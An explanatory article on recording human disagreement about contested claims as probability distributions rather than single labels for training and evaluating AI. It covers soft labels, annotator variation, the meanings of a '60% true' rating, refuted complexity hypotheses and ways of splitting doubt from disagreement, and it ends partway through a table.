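# Recording disagreement about contested claims as probability distributions, and using them to train and evaluate AI

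## Why one true-or-false label can be too little

AI developers train and test their systems on large collections of human judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive or a statement is true. A claim is contested when informed or sincere people disagree about whether it is true. Most people who build these collections record a single verdict even for contested claims. They could instead record a probability distribution, which shows how the verdicts, or the degrees of belief behind them, were divided. Much of the research on this alternative comes from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, though it has some roots in medical statistics.

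In an invented example, three panels of ten people rate the claim "Moderate coffee drinking lengthens life" on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

| Panel | Ratings | Mean | Ratings above 0.5 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten people say 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 of 10 | true |
| B | six say 1, four say 0 | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | true |
| C | six say 0.8, four say 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | true |

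Each of these thirty people is a rater, usually called an "annotator" in machine-learning papers. The number a rater gives is a credence, or how probable the rater thinks it is that the claim is true. A panel's rating distribution records how many raters gave each value. A vote share is the fraction of raters who gave a particular verdict. If a rating above 0.5 counts as a vote for "true", the vote share for "true" is 100% in panel A and 60% in panels B and C. A hard label is a single verdict stored for the item, usually the majority's. Here it is "true" for all three panels. A soft label is a set of probabilities over the possible verdicts, such as 60% true and 40% false.

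The hard label hides every difference between the panels. Nobody in panel A is confident either way. Panel B consists of two camps, each certain that the other is wrong, while the camps in panel C lean in opposite directions but leave room for doubt. Only the rating distribution distinguishes all three panels. A soft label computed from the mean credence is 60/40 for every panel. One computed from votes is still identical for panels B and C, and it is 100/0 for panel A, which makes the panel with the weakest convictions appear to have settled the matter.

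### What a label does in training and testing

Labels matter this much because supervised learning uses them both to train a model and to test it. A developer starts with items that people have already labelled, sets some aside, and trains the model on the rest. For each training item, the model computes a probability for every possible label. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the stored label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the stored label would get a higher probability next time. After many rounds, the developer runs the model on the items set aside and counts how often its most probable answer matches the label.

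A label is therefore both the target in training and the answer key in the test. If the coffee claim has the hard label "true", training pushes the model towards a probability of 1, which only six of the thirty raters would agree with. In the test, an answer of "false" counts as one full error, the same as a wrong answer about the capital of Italy.

Computer scientists call the stored verdict a gold label. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes projects in which one expert labels everything, projects in which two or three experts label each item and an adjudicator then picks the answer, and projects that buy labels from a crowd of mostly non-expert workers. When raters disagree, projects usually use the label most of them chose. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, still calls this majority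 voting the standard practice.

Individual raters can disagree with the majority label surprisingly often. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) report an emotion recognition study in which raters agreed with the majority, on average, less than half of the time. In a radiology study they also report, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. The radiology result is weaker evidence against the majority label, because some of the disagreements may be plain mistakes by the dissenting expert. Counting votes doesn't show whether a dissent is a mistake or a considered judgment, and much of the argument over the past half-century has been about which to assume.

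### From noise to information

The older assumption is that disagreement is error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. The method relies on the assumption that one true response exists and that every departure from it is noise. This assumption is reasonable for many entries in a medical record, and many later methods for cleaning up crowd labels share it.

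Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that each example has one correct label, using examples from their own work on medical texts. They had asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, the workers all chose "treats". They gave a range of answers for a sentence reporting that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. For a sentence linking a contrast agent to a disease in kidney patients, they split between "cause" and "side effect", and both readings seem reasonable. The amount of disagreement therefore showed how clearly a sentence expressed any relation at all, and a single label would have lost that information. Aroyo and Welty acknowledged that disagreement could also point to a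 careless worker.

The standard remedies did not help much. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, stricter guidelines removed disagreement by forcing raters into choices they did not believe, and quality did not improve. Using experts did not solve the problem either, because the medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences.

The article's evidence does not support its much larger claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and lies closest to agreement and consensus. The evidence concerns what sentences express, which ordinary readers can judge with some authority. Whether moderate coffee drinking lengthens life does not depend on who sits on the panel. Disagreement can be informative about the evidence, the wording or the people even if agreement is not what makes a claim true.

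The share of disagreement that is informative varies considerably. In their survey, Uma and colleagues collected evidence of disagreement even on tasks that look objective, such as marking parts of speech, where annotators cannot settle whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. But they also cite a large collection of texts in which raters marked what words such as "it" refer to. Raters disagreed on 64.3% of the items, and ambiguity accounted for only 12.6% of those disagreements.

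*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the newer view its usual name, "human label variation", meaning plausible variation in labelling as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. "Variation" is a little awkward for claims about the world. If one rater takes "moderate" to mean one cup a day and another takes it to mean five, their verdicts on the coffee claim can differ and both be right. But if they read the sentence identically and one answers 1 while the other answers 0, at least one of them is mistaken, and "disagreement" is the better word. Datasets of contested claims are likely to contain both cases, and a reader can't tell them apart from the numbers alone.

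How to handle the variation is a separate decision. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak "perspectivism", which gathers many labels per item and then reduces them to one, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all through training and testing. By November 2026, the case against discarding labels was familiar enough that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a paper mainly about something else, presented it as background. Munir and colleagues' review suggests that practice has changed more slowly.

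### Where the disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the item, the task or the rater. All three kinds could affect the coffee claim. The item is vague about what counts as moderate, and about whether "lengthens" means that coffee causes longer life or is only associated with it. In the task, unclear instructions make raters less consistent, and finer rating scales bring out more variation than a yes-or-no question. Fatigue and the order of the questions also shift answers. Raters differ in knowledge, temperament and moral values. The social groups they belong to predict their labels on some tasks, such as judging toxic language, and hardly at all on others, so Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's view from a demographic category.

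Raters also change their own answers. Xu and Jurgens cite the finding that people answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time, which comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023). Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different workers agreed with each other (66.7%).

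The study is small, it deliberately used items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and none of its tasks involved judging whether a claim about the world was true. A quarter is probably too high a rate of changed verdicts for easy items. Still, if the coffee raters behaved the same way, two or three people in each panel of ten would give a different verdict two weeks later, which is enough to overturn a six-to-four majority.

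Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that such repeat labels would separate the causes of disagreement, but their experiment did not support this. They reasoned that contradictions between raters who stuck to their own answers would suggest a real difference of view, while raters changing their own answers would suggest an ambiguous item. When two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories did not correspond to the measured agreement, and the two researchers often disagreed about the sorting.

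Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried a statistical route. They write the error that rater $i$ makes on item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the rater, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip. Two of their illustrations are claims. If one rater twice accepts that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures and another twice rejects it, the difference belongs to $\rho_i$. If a rater accepts on Monday that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and denies it on Tuesday, the change belongs to $\sigma_{ijt}$. The formula has no term for the effect of the task, which can be detected only by running the same items under different instructions.

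Chew and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 500 pairs of sentences that four raters had labelled, explained and then re-examined two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for occasions. When they counted only answers that the rater later rejected on review, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters. Four raters are too few to estimate that last figure precisely, but the reversal is large. It means that one must decide whether to assume a truth common to all raters or allow each rater their own before measuring how much disagreement is "noise", because the result depends on that choice.

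The sentence pairs came from *VariErr NLI* (2024), which also gives a reason not to trust every dissenting label. After the raters had checked their own explanations and one another's, outright errors often turned out to be mixed in with what had looked like legitimate variation.

### A dataset with a hundred raters per item

Many experiments on human disagreement use ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal built from two older English collections and described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). For each of its 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 raters chose whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie and colleagues picked pairs on which only three of the original five raters had backed the majority label, so the dataset contains far more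 disagreement than ordinary text would. A further part, with 1,532 items, poses a different question with two options. For example, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to measure how closely a model's probabilities match the human division of votes.

Adding raters changed the majority label for some pairs of sentences and revealed an even split for others. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence states that she is listening to music. The original five raters leaned towards "entailment", but of the hundred new raters, 93 chose "neutral" and 7 "entailment". The original label was an accident of the small sample. The majority label changed in about a quarter of the pairs from one collection and nearly a third from the other. In another pair, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second sentence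 states that the person is "falling to safety". The hundred raters split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral". Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Nie and colleagues regularly included items with near-unanimous answers and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right.

ChaosNLI told raters who felt uncertain to choose the best category anyway, so it records the share of raters who chose each category, but not how confident each rater was. A 50–50 split on the parachute example could come from two groups as confident as panel B, or from a hundred people who each thought the two categories were almost equally likely.

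## What "60% true" can mean

A figure such as "60% true" can leave unclear what it measures. People use such figures for at least four quantities: how well the evidence supports a claim, how many people affirm it, how well a vague word fits, and how many people understand an ambiguous sentence in a way that makes it true. These quantities often differ for the same claim, and each would take different evidence to correct.

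### Four quantities behind one number

The probability of truth, usually written $P(\text{true} \mid E)$, measures how strongly a body of evidence $E$ supports the claim. It can change when new evidence comes in, even though the fact it concerns stays the same. One outcome rarely shows the number to be wrong, because about 40% of claims rated at 60% should turn out to be false. Evidence that the rater overlooked would count against the number, as would a long list of claims rated at 60% of which far more or far fewer than 60% proved true (a failure of calibration).

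The vote share for "true" measures how a particular population answers a particular question at a particular time, not whether the claim is true. A larger or better-chosen sample can show that the figure is wrong. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen people answer "true", the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.05$, so the share in the whole population is probably between 50% and 70%. If six of ten do, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

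A degree of truth is meant for vague terms such as "tall" or "moderate". A rule assigns each case a number from 0 to 1 according to how well the term fits, for example by mapping cups of coffee per day to degrees of "moderate". The degree can be 0.6 even when all the facts are known. Degrees of truth also follow different arithmetic from probabilities. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and the degree of "A and B" is the lower of the two. If "this is moderate" has degree 0.6, then "this is moderate and not moderate" has degree 0.4, whereas the probability of a contradiction is 0. A rule is wrong if it ranks cases differently from competent speakers who know all the facts. It is much less clear what could show that a degree is 0.6 rather than 0.7, which is a standard objection to degrees of truth.

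The last quantity has no settled name; "sense share" will do. Let $s_r$ be the share of people who take the claim in sense $r$, and let $t_r$ be 1 if the claim is true in that sense and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{sense share} = \sum_r s_r t_r$$

Suppose 60% of raters take "moderate coffee drinking lengthens life" to mean that moderate coffee drinkers live longer on average, and 40% take it to mean that the coffee is the cause. If the first statement is true and the second is false, the sense share is 0.6. The vote share is also 0.6 only if every rater knows the facts. We could learn that the sense share is wrong by asking raters what they took the sentence to mean, or from new evidence about either statement. Rewording the claim so that it has only one sense can test whether ambiguity explains the disagreement. If raters still disagree, they were also disagreeing about something else.

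### Five hard cases

Suppose 60% of a panel affirm each claim below. The vote share is the same in every row, but the other three quantities vary.

| Claim | Probability of truth | Degree of truth | Sense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | close to 0 for anyone who has checked | 0 | 0 |
| "Four cups a day is moderate coffee drinking" | undefined, unless "moderate" has an exact but unknown limit | perhaps 0.6 | depends on where people draw the line |
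| "Cars drive on the left" | undefined until someone names a country | 0 or 1 once someone names a country | share of raters thinking of a country where it is true |
| "Eating meat is wrong" | depends on whether moral claims can be true at all | disputed | depends on which meat and which circumstances people have in mind |
| The 3SUM hypothesis (explained below) | high in 2024, practically 0 since October 2026 | 0 | 0 |

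The Sydney case is the simplest. Australia's capital is Canberra, so the vote share measures how common a mistake is. A 60/40 soft label would be a bad estimate of the truth here, though the majority's hard label would be worse.

In the coffee case, the raters already know everything relevant, because the number of cups is in the claim. Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so for them there is still something to be uncertain about. For everyone else, degree of truth seems the natural reading, but the share of "yes" votes may not measure it. If all ten members of a panel think that "moderate" fits four cups fairly well, but they can only answer "yes" or "no", all ten may tick "yes". The vote share is then 100%, although nobody thinks the word fits perfectly. The raters may also draw sharp lines in different places, one at three cups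 and another at five. Each line could count as a separate sense of the word, which makes degree of truth hard to distinguish from sense share.

The claim "Cars drive on the left" is incomplete because it doesn't name a country. Raters in Japan and Britain think of their own roads and say yes, while raters in France and the United States say no. The 60% mostly reflects where the project recruited its raters, and it would change if the project recruited elsewhere. Naming a country should remove the split, so the best remedy is to add one before anyone rates the claim.

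The moral claim is harder to treat this way. Some of the disagreement may come from wording, since one rater may be thinking of factory farms and another of hunting for food. Clearer wording would probably reduce the disagreement but not end it. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false, in which case the claim has no probability of being true. Their opponents think it has one, but there is no agreed list of settled moral claims to check anyone's probabilities against. Only the vote share has a clear meaning that both camps accept, and neither thinks a vote decides what is wrong.

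### Two hypotheses that experts believed

In the Sydney case, better-informed people could have corrected the panel, but two hypotheses in computer science show that even the best-informed people can be wrong as a group.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether some three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to 0. The textbook algorithm takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n^2$, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm can lower the exponent to $2-\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook algorithms take roughly $n^3$ steps, and the APSP hypothesis was that no algorithm can lower the exponent to $3-\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

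Researchers used these hypotheses to infer that many other problems were hard too. For each problem, they proved that a faster algorithm would also give a faster one for 3SUM or APSP. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) recount that specialists in computational geometry started using 3SUM in this way before the field of "fine-grained complexity" had a name, and that specialists in graph algorithms had used APSP since at least the early 2000s.

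In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch reproduces a text he had written two years earlier and never posted. In it, he called both hypotheses "widely believed" and shared the belief. The main reason he gave was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he described as worth noting but not mathematical evidence.

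Both hypotheses were false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) presented algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found the underlying algorithm after an employee gave it a cryptography problem, and it later verified the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Before October 2026, failures like theirs would have counted as more evidence that the problems were hard.

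The improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1% smaller than $n^2$, and constant factors, which this comparison ignores, could easily wipe out the gain. But the 3SUM hypothesis has no vague terms and ruled out every fixed improvement, so one improvement is enough to make it false. Calling it "99% true" would use the number in yet another sense, to mean closeness to the truth.

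It was also false in 2024, when specialists believed it, but assigning it a high probability may still have been reasonable at the time. Uncertainty about an empirical claim usually comes from missing observations, whereas a mathematical claim can remain uncertain even when every definition is known, because nobody has yet found the argument that settles it. Refusing to take a view isn't obviously better. Barak (2012) warned in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that science can have too much scepticism, and that researchers who discard everything short of a proof will not learn about computation any faster.

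The vote share would have hidden differences in the quality of the evidence, because a poll could have produced similar majorities for P ≠ NP and for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Gasarch's old text gives an extra reason for believing it. A fast algorithm for one such problem, satisfiability, would give fast algorithms for all problems with easily checked solutions. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the formula is true. Gasarch noted with regret that nothing comparable supported the 3SUM or APSP hypotheses.

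To guard against the failure of a single hypothesis, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu (2018), in *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, assumed only that at least one of the 3SUM hypothesis, the APSP hypothesis and the strong exponential-time hypothesis was true. The last of these is, roughly, that no algorithm for satisfiability is substantially faster than trying all the combinations. They called the combined assumption "very plausible" but acknowledged that the evidence for its parts was only circumstantial. Later in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis is false. The strong version implies the ordinary one, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, so the strong version is false too, and all three hypotheses were refuted that month.

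If someone had given each hypothesis a 90% chance of being true and treated the three as independent, they would have calculated the chance of all three being false as $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. The independence assumption is the weak point because much the same kind of evidence, a long failure to find anything better, supported all three. Whatever made that evidence misleading in one case could make it misleading in the others.

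Shared belief can also affect what evidence people look for. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom observed that most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it, as Paul Erdős had, and so concentrated on proving it. Treating each of their opinions as independent evidence would overstate the support for the conjecture. The parallel with 3SUM is only partial, because many people did look for faster 3SUM algorithms.

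Suppose a dataset from 2024 had recorded that 95% of specialists accepted the 3SUM hypothesis. That soft label would still be a correct record of what specialists thought in 2024, but it would have been nearly as bad as a hard label of "true" as an estimate of whether the hypothesis was true.

### The argument that the distribution is the ground truth

Machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" for the answer against which they train and test a model. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that for some data the distribution of human labels is itself this answer. Their reasoning, with an unstated premise filled in as the third step, runs as follows:

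1. On some items raters keep disagreeing, even when they are experts.
2. Such disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the concept or real differences in perception. It doesn't have to come from error or incompetence.
3. A really ambiguous item has no single correct label.
4. Training on a single label therefore teaches a model to be certain where certainty is out of place.
5. So the right target for these items is the distribution of labels.

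The conclusion covers only genuinely ambiguous items, such as the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, the politeness of messages, and unclear photographs. Singh and colleagues report that models trained on the distributions matched human disagreement better than models trained on majority labels. That result is useful, but it can't establish the conclusion, because scoring a model by its closeness to the human distribution already assumes that the distribution is the right answer.

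The first premise has plenty of support. The second is harder to apply because Singh and colleagues offer no test for telling genuine ambiguity from a mistake, and *VariErr NLI* found both in the same items. The biggest gap is between the fourth step and the fifth. Even if no single label is correct, it does not follow that the proportions in one panel are correct. That conclusion needs the further premise that the question is about how people judge the item.

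The further premise is easy to accept for politeness. Whether a request is polite depends largely on how people take it, so if 60% of the relevant population find it polite and 40% don't, there may be nothing further to discover. The premise is harder to accept for Singh and colleagues' photograph example. Five people label an unclear picture of an animal, three choosing "cat" and two "dog", and they consider it an error to collapse these answers into a single label. The distribution reasonably describes how people see the picture, but the animal was either a cat or a dog, and its owner would know which.

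A distribution from five people is also only a sample. If the first five labels for the woman with headphones had been the ground truth, the hundred later raters in ChaosNLI could not have corrected them. The thesis is more defensible if the ground truth is the distribution in a specified population and the collected labels are an estimate of it. Someone then has to choose the population, and that choice can change the distribution. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that raters' demographics affect politeness labels.

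### The objection from the flat Earth

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to the assumption that the proportion of people who give an answer is the probability that it is correct. They criticize some earlier papers on rater disagreement, but their objection applies equally to Singh and colleagues' thesis if that thesis is extended to factual claims. They cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat and 10% were unsure. A model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because a tenth of the population believes in it.

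Wagner and Abend point out that if a model draws each answer at random in proportion to the survey, about one user in ten will be told, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. None of these users will learn that most people disagree. This would be a poor way to represent disagreement even if every opinion were legitimate, because each answer contains only one opinion. They prefer an answer that describes how opinion is divided. For the separate question of whether a claim is true, they want the model to state a probability in its output.

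The vote share can also be too low. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time, even though the typical vote share for the correct answer stays at 60%. Wagner and Abend point out that this "wisdom of the crowd" effect holds only in some domains. It fails when raters share a source of error, as with Sydney, where nearly everyone who is wrong is probably wrong for the same reason.

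So a 60% vote share is compatible with the claim being almost certainly true, almost certainly false, or anything in between. Wagner and Abend are right about claims whose truth does not depend on the raters, such as those about Sydney, the shape of the Earth or the 3SUM hypothesis. The distribution is evidence, and its strength depends on how the raters formed their views.

Singh and colleagues are right about questions whose subject is human judgment itself, such as how polite a message seems or what an ordinary reader would take a sentence to imply. Borderline terms come close to this. How people use "moderate" largely determines what it means, so if most competent speakers refuse to apply it to four cups, it is hard to see what they could have missed. A graded scale would capture their usage better than a yes-or-no vote. The claim about driving on the left supports neither position, because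 its distribution results from something the question leaves out. For moral claims, many philosophers deny the third premise, that there is no single correct label. Even if the premise were accepted, the vote share would be a truth only about people's opinions, not a moral ground truth.

The coffee claim from the invented panels mixes several of these kinds. Its wording is vague and ambiguous, and even after the wording is clarified, the raters may be wrong about the medical fact. A single number for the claim cannot show these separately.

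### Recording the assertion and leaving the truth open

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to represent contested claims, as part of a design for an AI system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. When a source states $x$, the training data would contain the statement "source S asserted $x$", with details such as the author and date. This statement has a definite truth value even if $x$ is doubtful. "$x$ is true" becomes a separate, unobserved variable whose probability the system must infer. Only direct measurements, computed results, proven statements and the like go into the data as facts.

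The hidden variable gives the system a reason to do more than imitate. If many sources assert the same thing, one explanation is that it is true, and this can account for all of the assertions at once. Other explanations are that the sources copied each other or share a misconception. Let $A$ stand for the recorded assertions and $T$ for the hidden variable, with $T=1$ if the claim is true. Bayes' rule then gives

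$$\frac{P(T=1 \mid A)}{P(T=0 \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid T=1)}{P(A \mid T=0)} \times \frac{P(T=1)}{P(T=0)}$$

If Sydney, Australia's largest and best-known city, were also its capital, nearly everyone would know it, and it is unlikely that 40% of the Sydney panel would deny it. A 60/40 split is much more likely if the capital is a less famous city. The middle fraction is therefore well below 1, and the panel's answers count against the claim even though most of the panel affirmed it. To work this out, the system would need to know a fair amount about how people go wrong, and a vote share alone does not contain that information.

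A user could also ask such a system both what people would say and what is true. Bengio and colleagues intend the system to treat even scientific consensus as a set of assertions that it may come to doubt. For 3SUM, the entry "specialists asserted in 2024 that the hypothesis was true" would remain correct after October 2026. The refutation would enter the data as a proven statement, and only the probability of the hidden variable would fall sharply.

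Bengio and colleagues present the format partly as a reply to a philosophical objection. A system that learns from statements with definite truth values seems to need a theory of which statements have them. It has to assume either that contested claims, including moral ones, are true or false, or that they are neither, and both assumptions are controversial. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a certain person said "torture is wrong", even if they disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. The same treatment works for utterances that are plainly neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", and for preferences phrased as facts, such as "Red is the best color".

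This reply works for the records but is less convincing for the hidden variables. The design requires a variable "$x$ is true" whenever someone asserts $x$, and requires every variable to describe a definite property of the world. For "torture is wrong", a developer must either include the variable, which treats the sentence as something that can be true, or leave it out, which sides with the non-cognitivists. Bengio and colleagues concede part of this, since they do not guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truth and they restrict their accuracy guarantees to claims with definite truth values. Ambiguous claims raise a milder version of the problem, because a record that someone asserted the coffee claim would need a separate hidden variable for each thing the person might have meant.

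Bengio and colleagues state what converting raw text into assertion records must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They assume that truth will usually be the simplest explanation of what people assert, and that a system can extend the distinction between assertion and fact to subjects where the data contain almost no direct observations. They say experience would have to confirm both assumptions. Their accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Even an ideal version of the system could be wrong about a claim if it had little evidence or bad starting assumptions.

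## How to store both the average belief and the disagreement

A soft label over "true" and "false" contains only one free number, because its two probabilities must add to 1. A second number per claim is enough to distinguish the three coffee panels that have a mean of 0.6: A (ten people at 0.6), B (six at 1, four at 0) and C (six at 0.8, four at 0.3).

### The variance split

Let $r_i$ be the credence of rater $i$, $n$ the number of raters and $m$ their mean credence. The variance of the credences is

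$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 - m^2$$

The average of $r_i(1-r_i)$ is $m - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2$. When we add the two expressions, the sums of squares cancel, which leaves

$$m(1-m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i(1-r_i) + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The quantity $r(1-r)$ is 0 for a rater who is certain either way and highest, at 0.25, for a rater with a credence of 0.5. Its average therefore measures the raters' own doubt, while the variance measures their disagreement. The left-hand side depends only on the mean, so it is 0.24 for every panel.

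| Panel | Raters' own doubt | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

In panel C, for example, $r(1-r)$ is 0.16 for each of the six raters at 0.8 and 0.21 for each of the four at 0.3, so the average over all ten raters is 0.18.

The identity is a case of the law of total variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to classifiers whose predicted probabilities are themselves uncertain, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same formulas. In that literature, the first part is called "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning randomness that more data would not remove, and the second is called "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. These names are misleading for raters, so anyone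 who runs existing code on human ratings should rename the outputs. Panel A's doubt about coffee counts as "aleatoric" even though it is mostly a lack of medical knowledge, and Panel B's disagreement counts as "epistemic" even though recruiting more people like them would not reduce it.

Many machine-learning papers measure uncertainty with entropy, which can be split in a similar way but gives somewhat different answers. Suppose one pair of raters says 0.4 and 0.6, and another pair says 0.7 and 0.9. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs, but the entropy-based measure of disagreement is 0.029 bits for the first and 0.047 for the second. Sale and colleagues see it as an advantage that variance stays the same when all the values shift by the same amount. This is debatable for credences, because going from 0.7 to 0.9 nearly quadruples the odds, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 only a little more than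 doubles them. But variance is easier to compute and explain, which is probably a good enough reason to use it.

Economists have split the variance of forecasts in this way since the 1980s. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) applies the split to a European Central Bank survey in which each forecaster assigns probabilities to ranges of future inflation. The forecasters' own uncertainty makes up about 73% of the total variance, and disagreement makes up the rest. One credence per rater is enough for a claim that is either true or false, but the survey needs a whole distribution from each forecaster because inflation can take many values.

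### What each format keeps

The variance is the cheapest addition to a soft label, but other formats keep more. Here is panel C in five of them.

| Format | Panel C | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.6 true, 0.4 false | the split between doubt and disagreement |
| Mean and variance | 0.6 and 0.06 | the shape of the disagreement |
| Histogram with five bins | 4 raters in 0.2–0.4, 6 in 0.8–1 | exact answers, and who gave them |
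| Beta distribution | Beta(1.8, 1.2) | the existence of two camps |
| One row per rater | ten credences with rater codes | none of the answers |

Panels with quite different beliefs can have the same mean and variance. For example, a panel with eight raters at about 0.72 and two at about 0.11 would match panel C on both. But its minority is small and nearly sure the claim is false, while panel C has a large minority that leans mildly that way.

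A histogram would distinguish these two panels, but its bins can distort the numbers. Suppose a developer sorts credences into five equal bins, puts boundary values in the upper bin, and later replaces each answer with the midpoint of its bin. The mean becomes 0.7 for panel A, 0.58 for panel B and 0.66 for panel C, although all three means were 0.6 before binning. The doubt in panel B, where everyone was certain, rises from 0 to 0.09. The developer can avoid these errors by using one bin for each answer that the question allows.

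Changing the bins partway through a project can change the measured uncertainty. The US counterpart of the European survey halved its bin widths in 2014, and its measured uncertainty changed abruptly. Vansteenberghe warns that a careless reader would attribute the change to the inflation target announced in 2012. Averaging several people's histograms before analysing them is also risky. Two forecasters' histograms can both have a longer tail towards high inflation, while the average of the two has a longer tail towards low inflation because their central forecasts differ. Vansteenberghe therefore computes every statistic separately for each forecaster, then averages the results.

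A Beta distribution is a smooth curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $m = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and its variance is $m(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. For panel C, dividing $m(1-m)$ by the variance gives $0.24/0.06 = 4$, so $\alpha+\beta = 3$, and the mean of 0.6 gives Beta(1.8, 1.2). This curve has a single peak at 0.8, and you can't tell from it that four people said 0.3. No Beta distribution fits panel A or B, because $\alpha+\beta$ would have to be infinite for A and 0 for B. The Beta is a reasonable summary when credences spread out smoothly, but contested claims often divide people into camps.

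The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to three or more options, with one parameter per option. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) describes a neural network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution for each spoken utterance, whereas earlier systems predicted the emotion most raters chose. The network can flag utterances for which a majority of raters are unlikely to choose the same emotion.

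We can compute all of these summaries if we store one row per rater for each claim, but we cannot recover those rows from any summary. A hundred raters for each of 10,000 claims produce a million rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle, so storage is a poor reason to keep only a summary.

### Disagreement is not the same as having few raters

Statisticians also use Beta distributions to describe their uncertainty about a vote share in a whole population. They may start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, under which every share is equally likely. Each vote for "true" then adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each vote for "false" adds 1 to $\beta$.

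| Votes for "true" | Distribution | Standard deviation | Variance of the votes |
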